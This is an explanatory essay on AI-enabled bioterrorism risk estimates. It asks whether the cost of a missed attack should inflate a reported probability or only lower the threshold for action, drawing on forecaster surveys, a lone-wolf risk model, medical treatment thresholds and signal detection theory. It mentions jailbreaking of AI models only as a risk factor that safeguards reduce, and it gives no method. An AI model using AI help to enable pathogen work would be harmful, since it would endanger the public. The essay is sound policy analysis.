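# Whether the cost of missing an attack should change probability estimates of AI-enabled bioterrorism or only the threshold for acting on them

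## The question and the estimates in dispute

AI-enabled bioterrorism is the deliberate release of a dangerous pathogen by people who made or obtained it with the help of an AI system. No such attack has yet caused an epidemic, so a government that wants to estimate the probability of one has to rely on people's judgement rather than a record of past cases. The people giving estimates know that failing to prepare for an epidemic would be a far worse mistake than preparing for one that never comes. An engineered epidemic could kill hundreds of thousands of people in an unprepared country, while unnecessary precautions waste money and slow down some useful research.

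Suppose an adviser has reviewed the evidence and believes the risk of an AI-enabled bioterrorist attack is 1 percent a year. She thinks ministers should act on that figure but expects them to dismiss it. She could report 1 percent and argue that it is enough to justify action, or she could report 10 percent. The question is whether the cost of missing an attack gives her a good reason to report the higher number, or even to believe it, or whether that cost affects only how low a probability should be enough for ministers to act.

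### What the terms mean

The adviser's 1 percent is a degree of belief, meaning that she would regard a bet at 99 to 1 against the event as fair. Her estimates are calibrated if they match frequency, so that about 1 in 100 of the events she gives 1 percent occur. A single threat gives little chance to check this. A year without an attack has a probability of 99 percent if the risk is 1 percent and 90 percent if the risk is 10 percent, so one quiet year is only weak evidence for the lower figure. Even ten quiet years in a row favour it by a factor of only about 2.6. In practice, people judge a forecaster's calibration by her record on many other questions. If the adviser believes 1 percent but writes 10 percent because missing an attack would be harmful, her estimate is inflated.

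A miss is a failure to act on a threat that turns out to be real, and a false alarm is action against a threat that does not materialise. The difference in cost between them is the loss asymmetry, and the loss ratio is the cost of a miss divided by the cost of a false alarm. Each cost is measured relative to the best action in that case, so the cost of a miss includes only the harm that precautions would have prevented. The illustration used from here on assumes a loss ratio of 100 for the sake of arithmetic, but nobody has measured the ratio.

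Expected loss is the sum of the losses in each possible case, each multiplied by the probability of that case. If the loss is 1 unit for a false alarm and 100 for a missed attack, then at a risk of 1 percent, doing nothing has an expected loss of 0.01 × 100 = 1 unit, and taking the precaution has an expected loss of 0.99 × 1 = 0.99. At 10 percent, the expected losses are 10 units for doing nothing and 0.9 for the precaution. If the adviser changed the estimate in her memo from 1 to 10 percent, she would turn a near tie into an overwhelming case for action, though she has learned nothing new about the threat.

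### What experts and forecasters have said

The published estimates are close to the adviser's 1 percent, mostly below it, and are based on thin evidence. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), a sceptical review, described the studies then available as nascent, often speculative, or limited in method and transparency. Researchers have since done more to quantify the risk.

Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments. The survey ran from December 2024 to February 2025, according to a TIME article reposted by Wish Pittsburgh. Participants estimated the annual risk in 2028 of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. They then estimated the same risk under thirteen assumptions, each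 that large language models (LLMs, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) had reached a stated level of ability by early 2026.

The median expert put the baseline risk at 0.3 percent a year. The median rose to 1.5 percent when the experts assumed that an LLM could match the best team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments, and it rose by about as much under several other assumptions. (OpenAI's o3 model had met the virology condition by April 2025, years before most participants expected it.) According to *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, a summary by the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the survey, the experts included faculty from leading molecular biology laboratories, think-tank researchers, and people who had attended workshops on AI and biosecurity. Some of them presumably took up the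 subject because it worried them, which could pull the median upward. The superforecasters had not been drawn to the subject by worry, and their results were similar.

The survey also covered safeguards. The median expert put the annual risk at 1.25 percent if AI had enabled half of all non-experts to synthesise influenza. The risk would fall back to 0.4 percent, by the same estimate, if AI companies guarded against jailbreaking (prompts that get round a model's refusals) and the law required sellers of synthetic genetic material to screen their customers and orders. Since these epidemics kill at least 100,000 people, the drop of 0.85 percentage points corresponds to at least 850 fewer expected deaths a year, which an official can compare with the cost of the safeguards.

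*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports a later survey from the same institute. It asked a different group of 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists how likely an outbreak with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage was in 2028. Their median estimate was again 0.3 percent. That is a little surprising, because the earlier experts had given 1.5 percent on the condition that an LLM passed the virology test, and by then one had. The two surveys used different groups and definitions, so they don't show that anyone changed their mind. Still, the result suggests some caution about treating a conditional forecast as a prediction of what experts will say once the condition is met.

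A randomised trial by Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, prompted this second survey. The trial measured uplift, which is how much more capable a person is of carrying out a harmful task with an AI model than with other tools. For eight weeks, 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks of the kind involved in reconstructing a virus, some with the internet alone and some with LLMs as well. All three core tasks were completed by 6.6 percent of the internet group and 5.2 percent of the LLM group, but the difference was not statistically significant. The median forecaster had expected 12 percent in the internet group and 27 percent in the LLM group.

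After learning the results, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the risk, thirty left it unchanged, and nine raised it. The median fell by a third, from 0.3 to 0.2 percent, although the success rate with LLMs was only about a fifth of what forecasters had expected. One likely reason the median didn't fall further is that the survey counted accidental laboratory leaks as "human-caused," and these have little to do with whether a chatbot can train a novice. The same forecasters also considered a hypothetical repeat of the trial in which 25 percent succeeded with LLMs and 5 percent without, and their median rose to 0.7 percent.

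### A model of one kind of attack

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) breaks the estimate into parts, which shows the reasoning that a median leaves out. Luca Righetti, of the nonprofit research organisation GovAI, models only epidemics caused deliberately by a "lone wolf", meaning one person or a group of up to five acting without direction from a state or a terrorist organisation. He counts an outbreak as an epidemic if it kills more than 10,000 people.

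The model has six parameters. It starts with the number of people who have the education and money an attempt would require. Righetti multiplies this by the share who could produce a virus under good laboratory conditions, and then by the share of those who could also get past practical obstacles such as screening and the police. This gives the number of people able to do it, which he puts at about 89,000 today. The fourth parameter is the share who would try in a given year, which he sets below one in a million for every group. The fifth is the chance that a release grows into an epidemic, about 20 percent. Multiplying these five parameters and summing the results over three levels of education gives an annual probability of an epidemic of 0.15 percent. Multiplying that by the sixth parameter, the number of deaths in such an epidemic, gives about 2,000 expected deaths a year.

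Righetti then supposes that improved AI enables an additional 10 percent of graduates with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering to synthesise a virus as complex as influenza, and helps people draw up a workable plan. With no new safeguards, the number of capable people rises about elevenfold, to 981,000, and the annual risk rises about sevenfold, to 1.0 percent, or 14,000 expected deaths. The risk grows less because most of the newly capable people belong to groups that Righetti thinks are less likely to try than biologists with doctorates. If AI also helped to discover new pathogens, the annual risk would be 1.3 percent, or 52,000 expected deaths.

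The weakest input is the share of people who would try. Righetti rates the public evidence on it as low. In the AI scenario, he doubles it for everyone without a doctorate in laboratory biology, reasoning that more people will attempt something they expect to succeed at. The doubling is reasonable, but a rough multiplication of his central values suggests that the 1 percent would be about two-fifths lower without it.

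Six subject-matter experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model and entered their own values. Their combined medians were 0.1 percent a year at present and 0.6 percent in the AI scenario. The intervals were wide, as they were in Righetti's own estimates. The six experts alone gave 0.2 and 0.6 percent. All of them had read a draft with Righetti's figures before they answered, which he acknowledges may have anchored them. The model is also not independent of the first survey. Righetti is an author of both, he used the survey's answers to set several of the model's parameters, and he recruited the five superforecasters from the survey's participants. The similar results are therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two independent studies would be.

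The surveys and the model also count different events. The model excludes accidents, which the second survey includes, as well as attacks by states and organised groups. Its death threshold for an epidemic is also a tenth as high. David Manheim, who founded a research association on long-term risks, said in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* that "AI bio is not one thing, and biorisk is not one thing." An adviser who writes "1 percent" therefore has to specify which events the estimate covers.

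She could find a respectable source for 10 percent. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports a June 2026 study in which MIT researchers polled 272 experts on 24 kinds of AI risk. The panel put the chance of catastrophe from weapons and cyberattacks by 2030 above 10 percent, even with cost-effective mitigation. But this category covers far more than biology, and it counts a loss of over $100 billion as a catastrophe even if nobody dies. Also, 10 percent over five years is only about 2 percent a year. Using that figure in a memo on bioterrorism would therefore inflate the estimate.

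### Where the stakes could enter

The cost of missing an attack could affect what the adviser believes, the probability she reports, the standard of proof she applies to claims, and what ministers decide.

If the cost of missing an attack changed her belief, she would sincerely put the probability of an attack at 10 percent, partly because an attack would be so terrible. This idea has serious defenders, although it sounds like a plain error when stated this way. The evolutionary psychologists Martie Haselton and David Buss argue that natural selection can favour minds that lean towards the less harmful of two mistakes. They are explaining how minds came to work, not advising people how to think. Some epistemologists go further and hold that the stakes affect what a person is justified in believing.

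She might instead keep her belief at 1 percent and change only the number she reports. Few people openly defend this when it amounts to saying what one does not believe. In a more careful version from statistics, a statistician who must give one figure for an uncertain quantity can choose the one with the lowest expected loss. When an underestimate does more harm than an overestimate, that figure is generally higher than the average of what the statistician believes. Regulators do something similar when they publish a cautious upper estimate of a hazard.

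Advisers also assert things outright, such as that a certain model gives novices real help in the laboratory. When the evidence is incomplete, they risk accepting a false claim or rejecting a true one, which philosophers call inductive risk. Richard Rudner in the 1950s, and Heather Douglas more recently, argued that the amount of evidence one demands should depend on how bad each error would be. In Righetti's model, an adviser who accepts that AI has given graduates the two kinds of help he describes raises her estimate from 0.15 to 1.0 percent. If she accepted that claim on weaker evidence because the stakes are high, then the stakes have raised her estimate, even though she was honest at every step.

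The remaining possibility is to let the cost of missing an attack affect only the decision. This is the standard approach in decision theory, where probabilities are based on evidence, losses are based on values, and the two are combined when someone makes a decision. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey defended this position against Rudner, arguing that scientists should supply probabilities and leave it to others to act on them. Righetti similarly writes that his estimates can inform high-stakes decisions, but that he does not directly make those decisions in his report.

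Estimates are harder to keep separate from thresholds where an institution has fixed its threshold in advance. Righetti values the additional 12,000 deaths a year in his AI scenario at about $100 billion, which by his reading meets the definition of severe harm in OpenAI's framework for judging dangerous capabilities. His reviewers' median estimates imply about 6,000 additional deaths, worth roughly half as much at the same value per life. OpenAI's definition also mentions thousands of deaths, so either estimate might qualify. A rule based only on a $100 billion threshold would require action on Righetti's figures but not on his reviewers'. An adviser who thinks that threshold is too high can change the outcome only through her estimate, unless she can persuade someone to lower the threshold.

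## Keeping the estimate and lowering the threshold for action

Under decision theory, the adviser can keep her estimate at 1 percent. The harm from a missed attack instead affects the threshold for action, the probability at which a precaution becomes worth taking. When a missed attack would be far worse than a false alarm, that threshold can be very low.

### Deriving the threshold

Let p be the probability of an attack if ministers take no precaution, F the cost of a false alarm, and M the cost of a miss, with both costs measured against the best action as before. Doing nothing then has an expected loss of pM, and taking the precaution has one of (1 − p)F. The precaution has the lower expected loss when

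pM > (1 − p)F.

Adding pF to both sides turns this into p(F + M) > F, and dividing by F + M gives the action threshold:

p > F / (F + M).

With M = 100F, the threshold is 1/101, or 0.99 percent. The adviser's 1 percent only just exceeds it, which is why her two expected losses came out almost equal. The surveyed experts' baseline of 0.3 percent falls short, since doing nothing has an expected loss of 0.3 units and the precaution 0.997. At 1.5 percent, their median on the assumption that an LLM could match top virologists, doing nothing costs 1.5 units and the precaution 0.985, so ministers should act. (The survey figures include accidents, so they somewhat overstate the probability of an attack.)

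M is easy to overstate. Suppose a precaution costs C whether or not an attack comes, and prevents harm worth H if one does. A false alarm wastes C. A miss costs H − C, because not preparing saves C. Putting these into the formula gives a threshold of C/H, the cost of the precaution divided by the harm it would prevent. A loss ratio of 100 means that the precaution prevents harm worth 101 times its cost. If an epidemic would kill 500,000 people and a stockpile would save 1,000 of them, the threshold for buying the stockpile depends on the 1,000 lives it would save.

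### One estimate and several precautions

Precautions against the same attack can have very different thresholds. The table applies the C/H rule to three invented examples, in the same units as before, and compares each with doing nothing.

| Precaution | Cost | Harm prevented in an attack | Threshold | Worth taking at 0.3 percent? | Worth taking at 1.5 percent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small monitoring team | 0.1 | 50 | 0.2 percent | Yes | Yes |
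| Stockpile of protective equipment | 1 | 101 | 0.99 percent | No | Yes |
| Broad restrictions on research | 10 | 200 | 5 percent | No | No |

An adviser who reports 0.3 percent therefore gives ministers a reason to set up the monitoring team but not to buy the stockpile. If new evidence raises her estimate to 1.5 percent, they have a reason to buy the stockpile too, provided the two precautions don't overlap. But if the monitoring team is already at work and would prevent 50 of the 101 units of harm that the stockpile was meant to prevent, the stockpile can prevent only the other 51. Its threshold then rises to about 2 percent, so an estimate of 1.5 percent is no longer high enough to justify buying it.

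Inflating an estimate to justify one measure on the ladder can also trigger measures that cost more than they are worth. Suppose an adviser writes 10 percent instead of 1 percent to make sure that ministers buy the stockpile. Her figure now also exceeds the 5 percent threshold for restricting research. At her real estimate, those restrictions have an expected benefit of 1 percent of 200, or 2 units, and they cost 10. She cannot inflate the number for one purpose only, because ministers will use it for other decisions, and other readers may have different loss ratios.

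She may also be correcting for harm that ministers have already taken into account. If she raises her estimate from 0.3 percent to 3 percent because a missed attack would do so much harm, and they then apply a threshold of 0.99 percent for the same reason, that harm is counted twice.

New evidence makes the problem worse. Under Bayes' rule, evidence multiplies the odds of an event by a likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable the evidence would be if the event were coming than if it were not. Suppose a well-run trial halves the odds of an attack. An adviser who started at 1 percent moves to about 0.5 percent and stops recommending the stockpile. One who started at an inflated 10 percent moves to about 5.3 percent and keeps recommending it, even though she updated correctly on the trial.

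Keeping the probability estimate separate from the threshold for action also makes disagreements easier to settle. Two officials who disagree about the stockpile may differ over how likely an attack is or over how many lives and how much money are at stake. More research on the threat can help with the first disagreement, but the second is partly about values, and an expert in biology has no special authority on how much public money a life is worth.

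Advisers may still be tempted to exaggerate. The threshold falls towards zero as the loss ratio M grows, and at a ratio of 10,000 it is 0.01 percent, below every median estimate in the surveys. An adviser who has promised not to inflate p could therefore inflate M and get the same result. But her colleagues could at least check a definite claim about how much harm the precaution would prevent and what it would cost.

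The adviser worried that ministers would dismiss 1 percent as too small to bother with. She cannot make them follow the rule, but she can put the threshold next to the estimate in her memo, so that ministers who reject the precaution have to explain which of the two numbers they think is wrong.

### Treatment thresholds in medicine

The physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer published this rule in 1975 as a way to decide whether to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. Nixon, Momotaz and colleagues (2024) restate the derivation in *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making*. A doctor assigns a loss to treating and to not treating, both for a sick patient and for a healthy one. M is the loss from leaving a sick patient untreated minus the loss from treating one, and F is the loss from treating a healthy patient minus the loss from leaving one untreated.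 If r is the loss ratio M/F, the threshold is 1/(r + 1), which is equivalent to the formula above.

Nixon and colleagues argue that the rule was never widely used in practice because it requires a doctor to put numbers on all four losses first. They propose that the doctor instead start with the probability, calculate (1 − p)/p, the loss ratio at which treating and not treating have the same expected loss, and then ask whether the real ratio is higher. At a probability of 20 percent, the break-even ratio is 4.

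In one of their cases, a healthy 40-year-old woman comes to an emergency department with chest pain. A routine urine test finds bacteria, but she has no symptoms of a urinary infection. Earlier research suggests she has about a 6 percent chance of developing them. The doctor has to decide whether to prescribe antibiotics now.

Dividing 0.94 by 0.06 gives about 16, so antibiotics make sense only if leaving her untreated would be at least 16 times as bad as treating her unnecessarily. Looking first at her health, Nixon and colleagues expect a missed infection to be worse than a needless prescription, but not 16 times worse, since the infection seldom spreads to the kidneys and antibiotics have side effects. They judge that money and the risk of antibiotic resistance both count against treatment. They therefore advise her to wait and see, in line with current guidelines, without having to adjust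 the 6 percent estimate.

A minister who has no idea what the loss ratio for bioterrorism is can use the same method, because it is easier to judge whether the ratio is above a given number than to say exactly what it is. At a probability of 0.3 percent, a precaution is worth taking if a miss would be more than about 332 times as bad as a false alarm. The ratio needed is about 66 at 1.5 percent, and about 666 at the 0.15 percent that Righetti's model gives for present-day lone-wolf attacks.

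In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer added a third option, ordering a test first, which gives the doctor two thresholds. Below the "testing" threshold, she should neither test nor treat. Above the "test-treatment" threshold, she should treat at once, because a negative result would not reassure her enough to justify the cost and risk of the test. Between the two, she should test and follow the result.

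This third option could matter for bioterrorism, as some invented numbers show. Keep the loss ratio of 100, and imagine a test that costs 0.05 units, detects 90 percent of real threats and wrongly flags 10 percent of false ones. The expected loss from testing and following the result is

0.05 + 10p + 0.1(1 − p).

The first term is the price of the test, the second is the expected loss from threats it misses, and the third is the expected loss from its false alarms. Their sum is lower than the expected loss from doing nothing, 100p, once p exceeds about 0.17 percent, and lower than the expected loss from acting at once, 1 − p, until p reaches about 7.8 percent. An estimate of 0.3 percent would therefore be too low to justify the precaution but high enough to justify the test. At 1.5 percent, ministers should still test before they act.

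That result depends heavily on the quality of the test. If the test detected only 60 percent of real threats and flagged 40 percent of false ones, the range of probabilities in which testing is the best choice would shrink to between 0.75 and 1.35 percent, which excludes both estimates. Nobody has a test that can predict next year's attacks with close to 90 percent reliability. Officials could learn something from a trial like Active Site's about what novices can do with an LLM, but very little about whether anyone intends to carry out an attack.

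### Judging a forecast by the decisions it supports

A threshold also shows how someone weighs the two errors. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* gives the example of a man who would have a biopsy for prostate cancer only if his risk were at least 20 percent. He is treating a missed cancer as four times as harmful as an unnecessary biopsy, since 0.8 divided by 0.2 is 4.

Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin used this relationship in *Decision curve analysis* (2006) to compare models that predict disease. For a threshold t and a group of n patients, the net benefit of using a model is

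(true positives / n) − (false positives / n) × t/(1 − t).

The final factor converts false positives into the same units as true positives. Suppose 100 men in a group of 1,000 have cancer, and at the 20 percent threshold a model selects 80 of them for biopsy along with 120 healthy men. The model's net benefit is 0.08 − 0.12 × 0.25 = 0.05. The net benefit of a biopsy for everyone is 0.1 − 0.9 × 0.25 = −0.125, and that of a biopsy for nobody is zero. As *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* explains, analysts repeat the calculation over a range of thresholds and compare the model with both defaults.

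The method illustrates the case for keeping the estimate separate from the threshold. Patients who fear cancer more can use a lower threshold without changing the probabilities the model reports. Suppose a programmer doubles every reported risk because missing a cancer is so serious. A man who thinks a missed cancer is four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy has a true risk of 10 percent, but he is told 20 percent and has the biopsy. At 10 percent, that choice makes sense only for someone who thinks a missed cancer is at least nine times as bad, so the programmer has replaced the man's values without telling him.

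But calibration alone does not make a forecast useful. A model that gave all 1,000 men a 10 percent risk would be perfectly calibrated but would not help any of them decide. Its net benefit at the 20 percent threshold would be zero, the same as having no model.

*The threshold model revisited* ranks the threshold model among the most important advances in medical decision-making, but reports that few clinicians use it. Doctors often treat at probabilities above or below the thresholds derived from expected-loss calculations, and differences in their personal thresholds may explain part of the wide variation in medical practice.

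### Doctors' own probabilities

Keeping the estimate separate from the threshold requires people to estimate a probability without letting the action they favour affect it, and they may not be able to. Morgan, Pineles and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing*, surveyed 553 US primary care practitioners, about nine in ten of them doctors and just over half still in residency training. Each read short descriptions of patients and estimated the probability of a disease before a test, after a positive result and after a negative one. An expert panel compared the answers with the best published evidence. All figures in the table are percentages.

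| Suspected condition | Before the test: evidence | Before the test: median estimate | After a positive result: evidence | After a positive result: median estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 25–42 | 80 | 46–65 | 95 |
| Breast cancer | 0.2–0.3 | 5 | 3–9 | 50 |
| Cardiac ischaemia (poor blood supply to the heart) | 1–4.4 | 10 | 2–11 | 70 |
| Urinary tract infection | 0–1 | 20 | 0–8.3 | 80 |

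Most of the error was in the practitioners' estimates before any test. For the urine culture, they adjusted their estimates by about the right amount, but they started so high that they still ended far too high, like the adviser who updates correctly from 10 percent. For other tests, they also adjusted by the wrong amount. A clear mammogram should cut the odds of breast cancer by at least three quarters, but the median practitioner did not lower them at all.

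Nixon and colleagues suggest that some of these doctors may have reported inflated estimates. When asked how likely a disease was, they may have answered with something closer to how ready they were to treat it, which would include how bad it would be to miss it. Assuming that the doctors' real beliefs were accurate, Nixon and colleagues calculated that loss ratios of 15.8 for pneumonia, 16.7 for breast cancer and 21.4 for coronary artery disease would produce the reported numbers. An older study of doctors' attitudes to treating pneumonia implied a similar ratio of 14.7.

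The hypothesis remains untested. Any overestimate can be converted into a loss ratio this way, whatever its cause, so a plausible ratio is weak evidence about the cause. Morgan and colleagues also asked about an unnamed disease that affects 1 person in 1,000 and a test that detects every case and gives a false positive in 5 percent of healthy people. Someone who tests positive has about a 2 percent chance of having the disease, but the median answer was 95 percent. The question mentioned no patient and no harm from a missed diagnosis, so fear of a miss is unlikely to explain that mistake. Morgan and colleagues point instead to familiar errors, such as neglecting how rare a disease is, and note that many of the practitioners work in places where patients are sicker than average. For the two infections, they add that doctors often rightly prescribe antibiotics when the probability is only moderate,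 a habit that could influence how likely an infection seems.

The pneumonia case suggests that doctors may not need an inflated estimate to justify treatment. After a negative chest X-ray, the median practitioner put the probability of pneumonia at 50 percent, against 10 to 19 percent in the evidence, and 72.5 percent of practitioners would have prescribed antibiotics. With a loss ratio of 14.7, the threshold for treatment is about 6 percent. If that ratio is roughly right, prescribing was reasonable even at 10 to 19 percent. In the urinary infection case, by contrast, 71 percent would have given antibiotics to a man with a positive culture but no pain or difficulty urinating, although the true probability of infection was at most about 8 percent and guidelines generally advise against treating bacteria without symptoms. Morgan and colleagues did not test whether the high estimates caused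 these decisions, though *Do physician outcome judgments and judgment biases contribute to inappropriate use*, a research protocol, cites surveys in which doctors' choice of drugs followed their judgement of the likely outcomes.

There is more direct evidence that preferences can distort probability estimates, but it comes from members of the public. Levy and Hershey (2008), in *Value-Induced Bias in Medical Decision Making*, asked online volunteers to imagine that they had a serious illness with two possible diagnoses. The available treatment had the same "small probability" of success for both. Half estimated that probability before learning their diagnosis and half afterwards, when they could adjust the estimate to fit the choice they preferred.

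When the diagnosis was more serious and treatment was the obvious choice, the two groups gave the same average estimate. When the diagnosis was less serious and the decision was close, estimates were more strongly correlated with the desire for treatment among volunteers who already knew their diagnosis. This is some reason for concern about the adviser, because her estimate of 1 percent is almost exactly at the 0.99 percent threshold. If advisers behave like these volunteers, her preferences are most likely to affect her estimate when the decision is this close, and they could lower it as easily as raise it.

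### Smallpox vaccination in 2003

Researchers have applied the threshold approach to bioterrorism before. In early 2003 the US government began a programme to vaccinate up to 500,000 health workers and emergency staff against smallpox, a disease that no longer occurred naturally but that terrorists might obtain. The vaccine kills a small number of the people who receive it. *A Model for a Smallpox-Vaccination Policy* (Bozzette, Boer and colleagues, 2003) simulated several kinds of attack and calculated when vaccinating people in advance would prevent more deaths than it caused.

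"A Model for a Smallpox-Vaccination Policy" estimated that an attack on a building would kill 300 people and a severe attack on an airport would kill 54,729, if the authorities isolated patients and vaccinated their contacts. Vaccinating health workers beforehand would cause 25 deaths across the country. It would save lives on balance if the probability was above 22 percent for the building attack or above 0.2 percent for the severe airport attack.

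The threshold is the number of deaths vaccination would cause divided by the number it would prevent in an attack, so dividing the 25 vaccine deaths by the threshold gives the lives saved. That is about 114 lives in the building attack (25 / 0.22) and about 12,500 in the airport attack (25 / 0.002). The loss ratio is therefore about 3.5 for the building attack and about 500 for the airport attack, although the vaccine, the health workers and the disease are the same. A single loss ratio for "bioterrorism" would not have helped the officials who had to decide whether to vaccinate.

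Vaccinating the public as well would cause 482 vaccine deaths, or 457 more than vaccinating health workers alone. Bozzette and colleagues concluded that an attack would have to be much more probable to justify this. A rough calculation from their figures puts the threshold at about 1.1 percent, more than five times the one for health workers, even if vaccinating the public prevented all of the roughly 42,000 deaths that remained in the airport attack. The true threshold must be higher, since no programme would prevent every death.

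Their conclusions do not depend on an estimate of how likely an attack was. They favoured vaccinating health workers unless the likelihood of any attack was very low, and vaccinating the public only if a national attack or several attacks were likely. An official could get a probability from intelligence analysts and compare it with these thresholds, as long as both referred to the same kind of attack over the same period. If the vaccine protects people for several years, she would need to convert an annual estimate to cover that whole period, because she is weighing several years of risk against a single round of side effects.

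By late March 2003 about 26,000 civilians had received the vaccine, according to Contemporary Pediatrics, or around 5 percent of the number planned. Many health workers were reluctant because they worried about side effects and about who would compensate people harmed by them. A nurse bears the whole risk of her own vaccination but receives only part of the benefit, so she could reasonably refuse even if an attack was probable enough to justify the programme for the country. A precaution that few people accept will prevent less harm than Bozzette and colleagues assumed in their model, but the low turnout does not show that they set the threshold too low.

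### Where the comparison with medicine weakens

McClelland (2011), in *Use of Signal Detection Theory as a Tool for Enhancing Performance*, argues that medicine is an imperfect but useful model for intelligence work. Doctors and analysts both make quick judgements from partial and conflicting information, often with a lot at stake, and must decide when the evidence is strong enough to raise an alarm. He credits careful evaluation of doctors' judgements with large improvements in patients' health, and expects similar gains if intelligence agencies track the accuracy of their forecasts.

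A doctor has two advantages that an adviser on AI-enabled bioterrorism lacks. The first is base rates, the frequency of a condition among similar people. The 6 percent in the antibiotics case came from studies that followed women with bacteria in their urine and counted how many fell ill. No such count exists for AI-enabled epidemics. The second advantage is repetition. A doctor who treats hundreds of patients can find out how often she was wrong and correct herself, while the adviser may never see an attack in her career.

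The threshold formula is still valid for a single decision, because it weighs possible losses and does not depend on the decision recurring. It is much harder to be sure whether the probability of an attack is above or below the threshold. Published estimates fall on both sides of the threshold in the running illustration, so an honest adviser who was wrong by a factor of four could easily recommend the wrong course. The loss ratio is also uncertain, and the smallpox model shows how far it can vary from one attack to another.

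Waiting is also less safe when preparing for an epidemic. The woman with bacteria in her urine can take antibiotics later if symptoms appear, which limits the harm from a miss. A country that needs years to build a stockpile cannot wait until an epidemic has begun. That difference raises M and lowers the threshold for action, but it does not affect the probability of an epidemic.

The lack of base rates also makes an inflated estimate harder to detect. Morgan and colleagues could tell that 80 percent was too high for pneumonia because other researchers had measured how often such patients have it. If the adviser writes 10 percent, her colleagues have no such measurement to compare it with.

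## Sensitivity and response criterion in biological threat warnings

Warnings usually begin with evidence, such as an intelligence report, a laboratory result or an AI model's score on a test. Someone then has to decide how strong the evidence must be to raise the alarm. Signal detection theory, which grew out of wartime efforts to spot aircraft on radar, describes that decision. It separately measures how well a detector distinguishes real threats from background and how readily it sounds the alarm.

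### Two overlapping distributions

Suppose a team reviews reports of possible biological threats and scores each one for how alarming the evidence looks. Most reports have innocent explanations, which signal detection theory calls noise, and a few concern real threats, which it calls signals. Real threats get higher scores on average, but some leave few traces, and some innocent events look sinister. A graph of the scores therefore shows two overlapping bell curves, one for noise and one for signals.

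The team's response criterion is the score above which it chooses to warn ministers. A warning about a real threat is a hit, and the two possible errors are again misses and false alarms. The hit rate is the share of real threats that lead to a warning. The false-alarm rate is the share of innocent cases that lead to a warning, not the share of warnings that turn out to be false.

Sensitivity, written d', is the distance between the peaks of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. If the curves have the same width, it can be calculated from the two rates:

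d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

where z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve.

The encyclopedia article *Signal Detection Theory* (Wixted, 2026) illustrates d' with a memory test. Two people study 25 faces and later see them again, mixed with 25 new ones. One person recognises 84 percent of the old faces and wrongly claims to recognise 16 percent of the new ones. The other recognises 98 percent of the old faces but also claims to recognise half of the new ones. d' is about 2 for both, which means they can tell old faces from new ones equally well. The second person is right less often overall, 74 percent of the time compared with 84 percent, because they are readier to say yes.

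Each criterion gives a detector one hit rate and one false-alarm rate, and plotting these pairs for every possible criterion produces the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. A detector that guesses stays on the diagonal, where the two rates are equal, and a better detector's curve bends further above it. When a miss becomes more harmful, a warning team has a reason to move to another point on its curve, where it catches more threats and raises more false alarms. To get a better curve, it needs better evidence, such as a more reliable source or a more specific laboratory test.

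### Where to set the criterion

The best criterion follows from the action threshold, if ministers take the precaution whenever the team warns them. Let p be the probability of a real threat before the team looks at the evidence, and L the likelihood ratio of the evidence. After seeing it, the team should put the odds of a threat at L × p/(1 − p). The precaution is worth taking when those odds exceed F/M, the cost of a false alarm divided by the cost of a miss. The team should therefore warn when

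L > [(1 − p)/p] / (M/F).

In words, the likelihood ratio must exceed the prior odds against the threat divided by the loss ratio.

Suppose the team has a d' of 2 and 1 percent of the cases it reviews are real threats, so the prior odds against a threat are 99 to 1. If a missed threat and a false alarm are equally harmful, the team should warn only when the evidence is at least 99 times as probable under a real threat as under an innocent explanation. If a missed threat is 100 times as harmful as a false alarm, the required likelihood ratio falls to 0.99. The team should then warn even when the evidence is neutral, because the 1 percent prior is just above the threshold for action.

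The criterion is the score at which the evidence reaches a given likelihood ratio, L. With scores measured in standard deviations above the average innocent case, it equals d'/2 + ln(L)/d'. It is about 3.3 when a miss and a false alarm carry equal losses, and just under 1 when the loss from a miss is 100 times larger. The table shows the results for 10,000 cases, of which 100 are real threats. Its last column gives the average loss per case when a miss loses 100 units and a false alarm loses 1. For comparison, never warning would lose 1 unit per case and always warning would lose 0.99.

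| Detector | Threats caught, out of 100 | False alarms, out of 9,900 | Share of alarms that are true | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| d' = 2, criterion for equal costs | 10 | 5 | 67 percent | 0.90 |
| d' = 2, criterion for a loss ratio of 100 | 84 | 1,583 | 5 percent | 0.32 |
| d' = 3, criterion for a loss ratio of 100 | 93 | 666 | 12 percent | 0.13 |
| d' = 2, loss ratio of 100, prior inflated to 10 percent | 99 | 5,750 | 2 percent | 0.59 |

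If the team sets its criterion as though misses and false alarms were equally bad, its warnings are usually right, but it misses nine threats in ten. The looser criterion catches 84 percent of threats and raises false alarms in 16 percent of innocent cases. Because innocent cases are far more common than threats, only about one alarm in 20 is true. The looser criterion is still better when misses do so much more harm than false alarms, because it cuts the average loss by almost two-thirds.

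If this team raises an alarm, the probability of a threat rises from 1 percent to about 5 percent on average. Ministers should act, because 5 percent is well above the 0.99 percent threshold, but they would be wrong to conclude that an attack is likely. If the team stays silent, the probability falls to about 0.2 percent.

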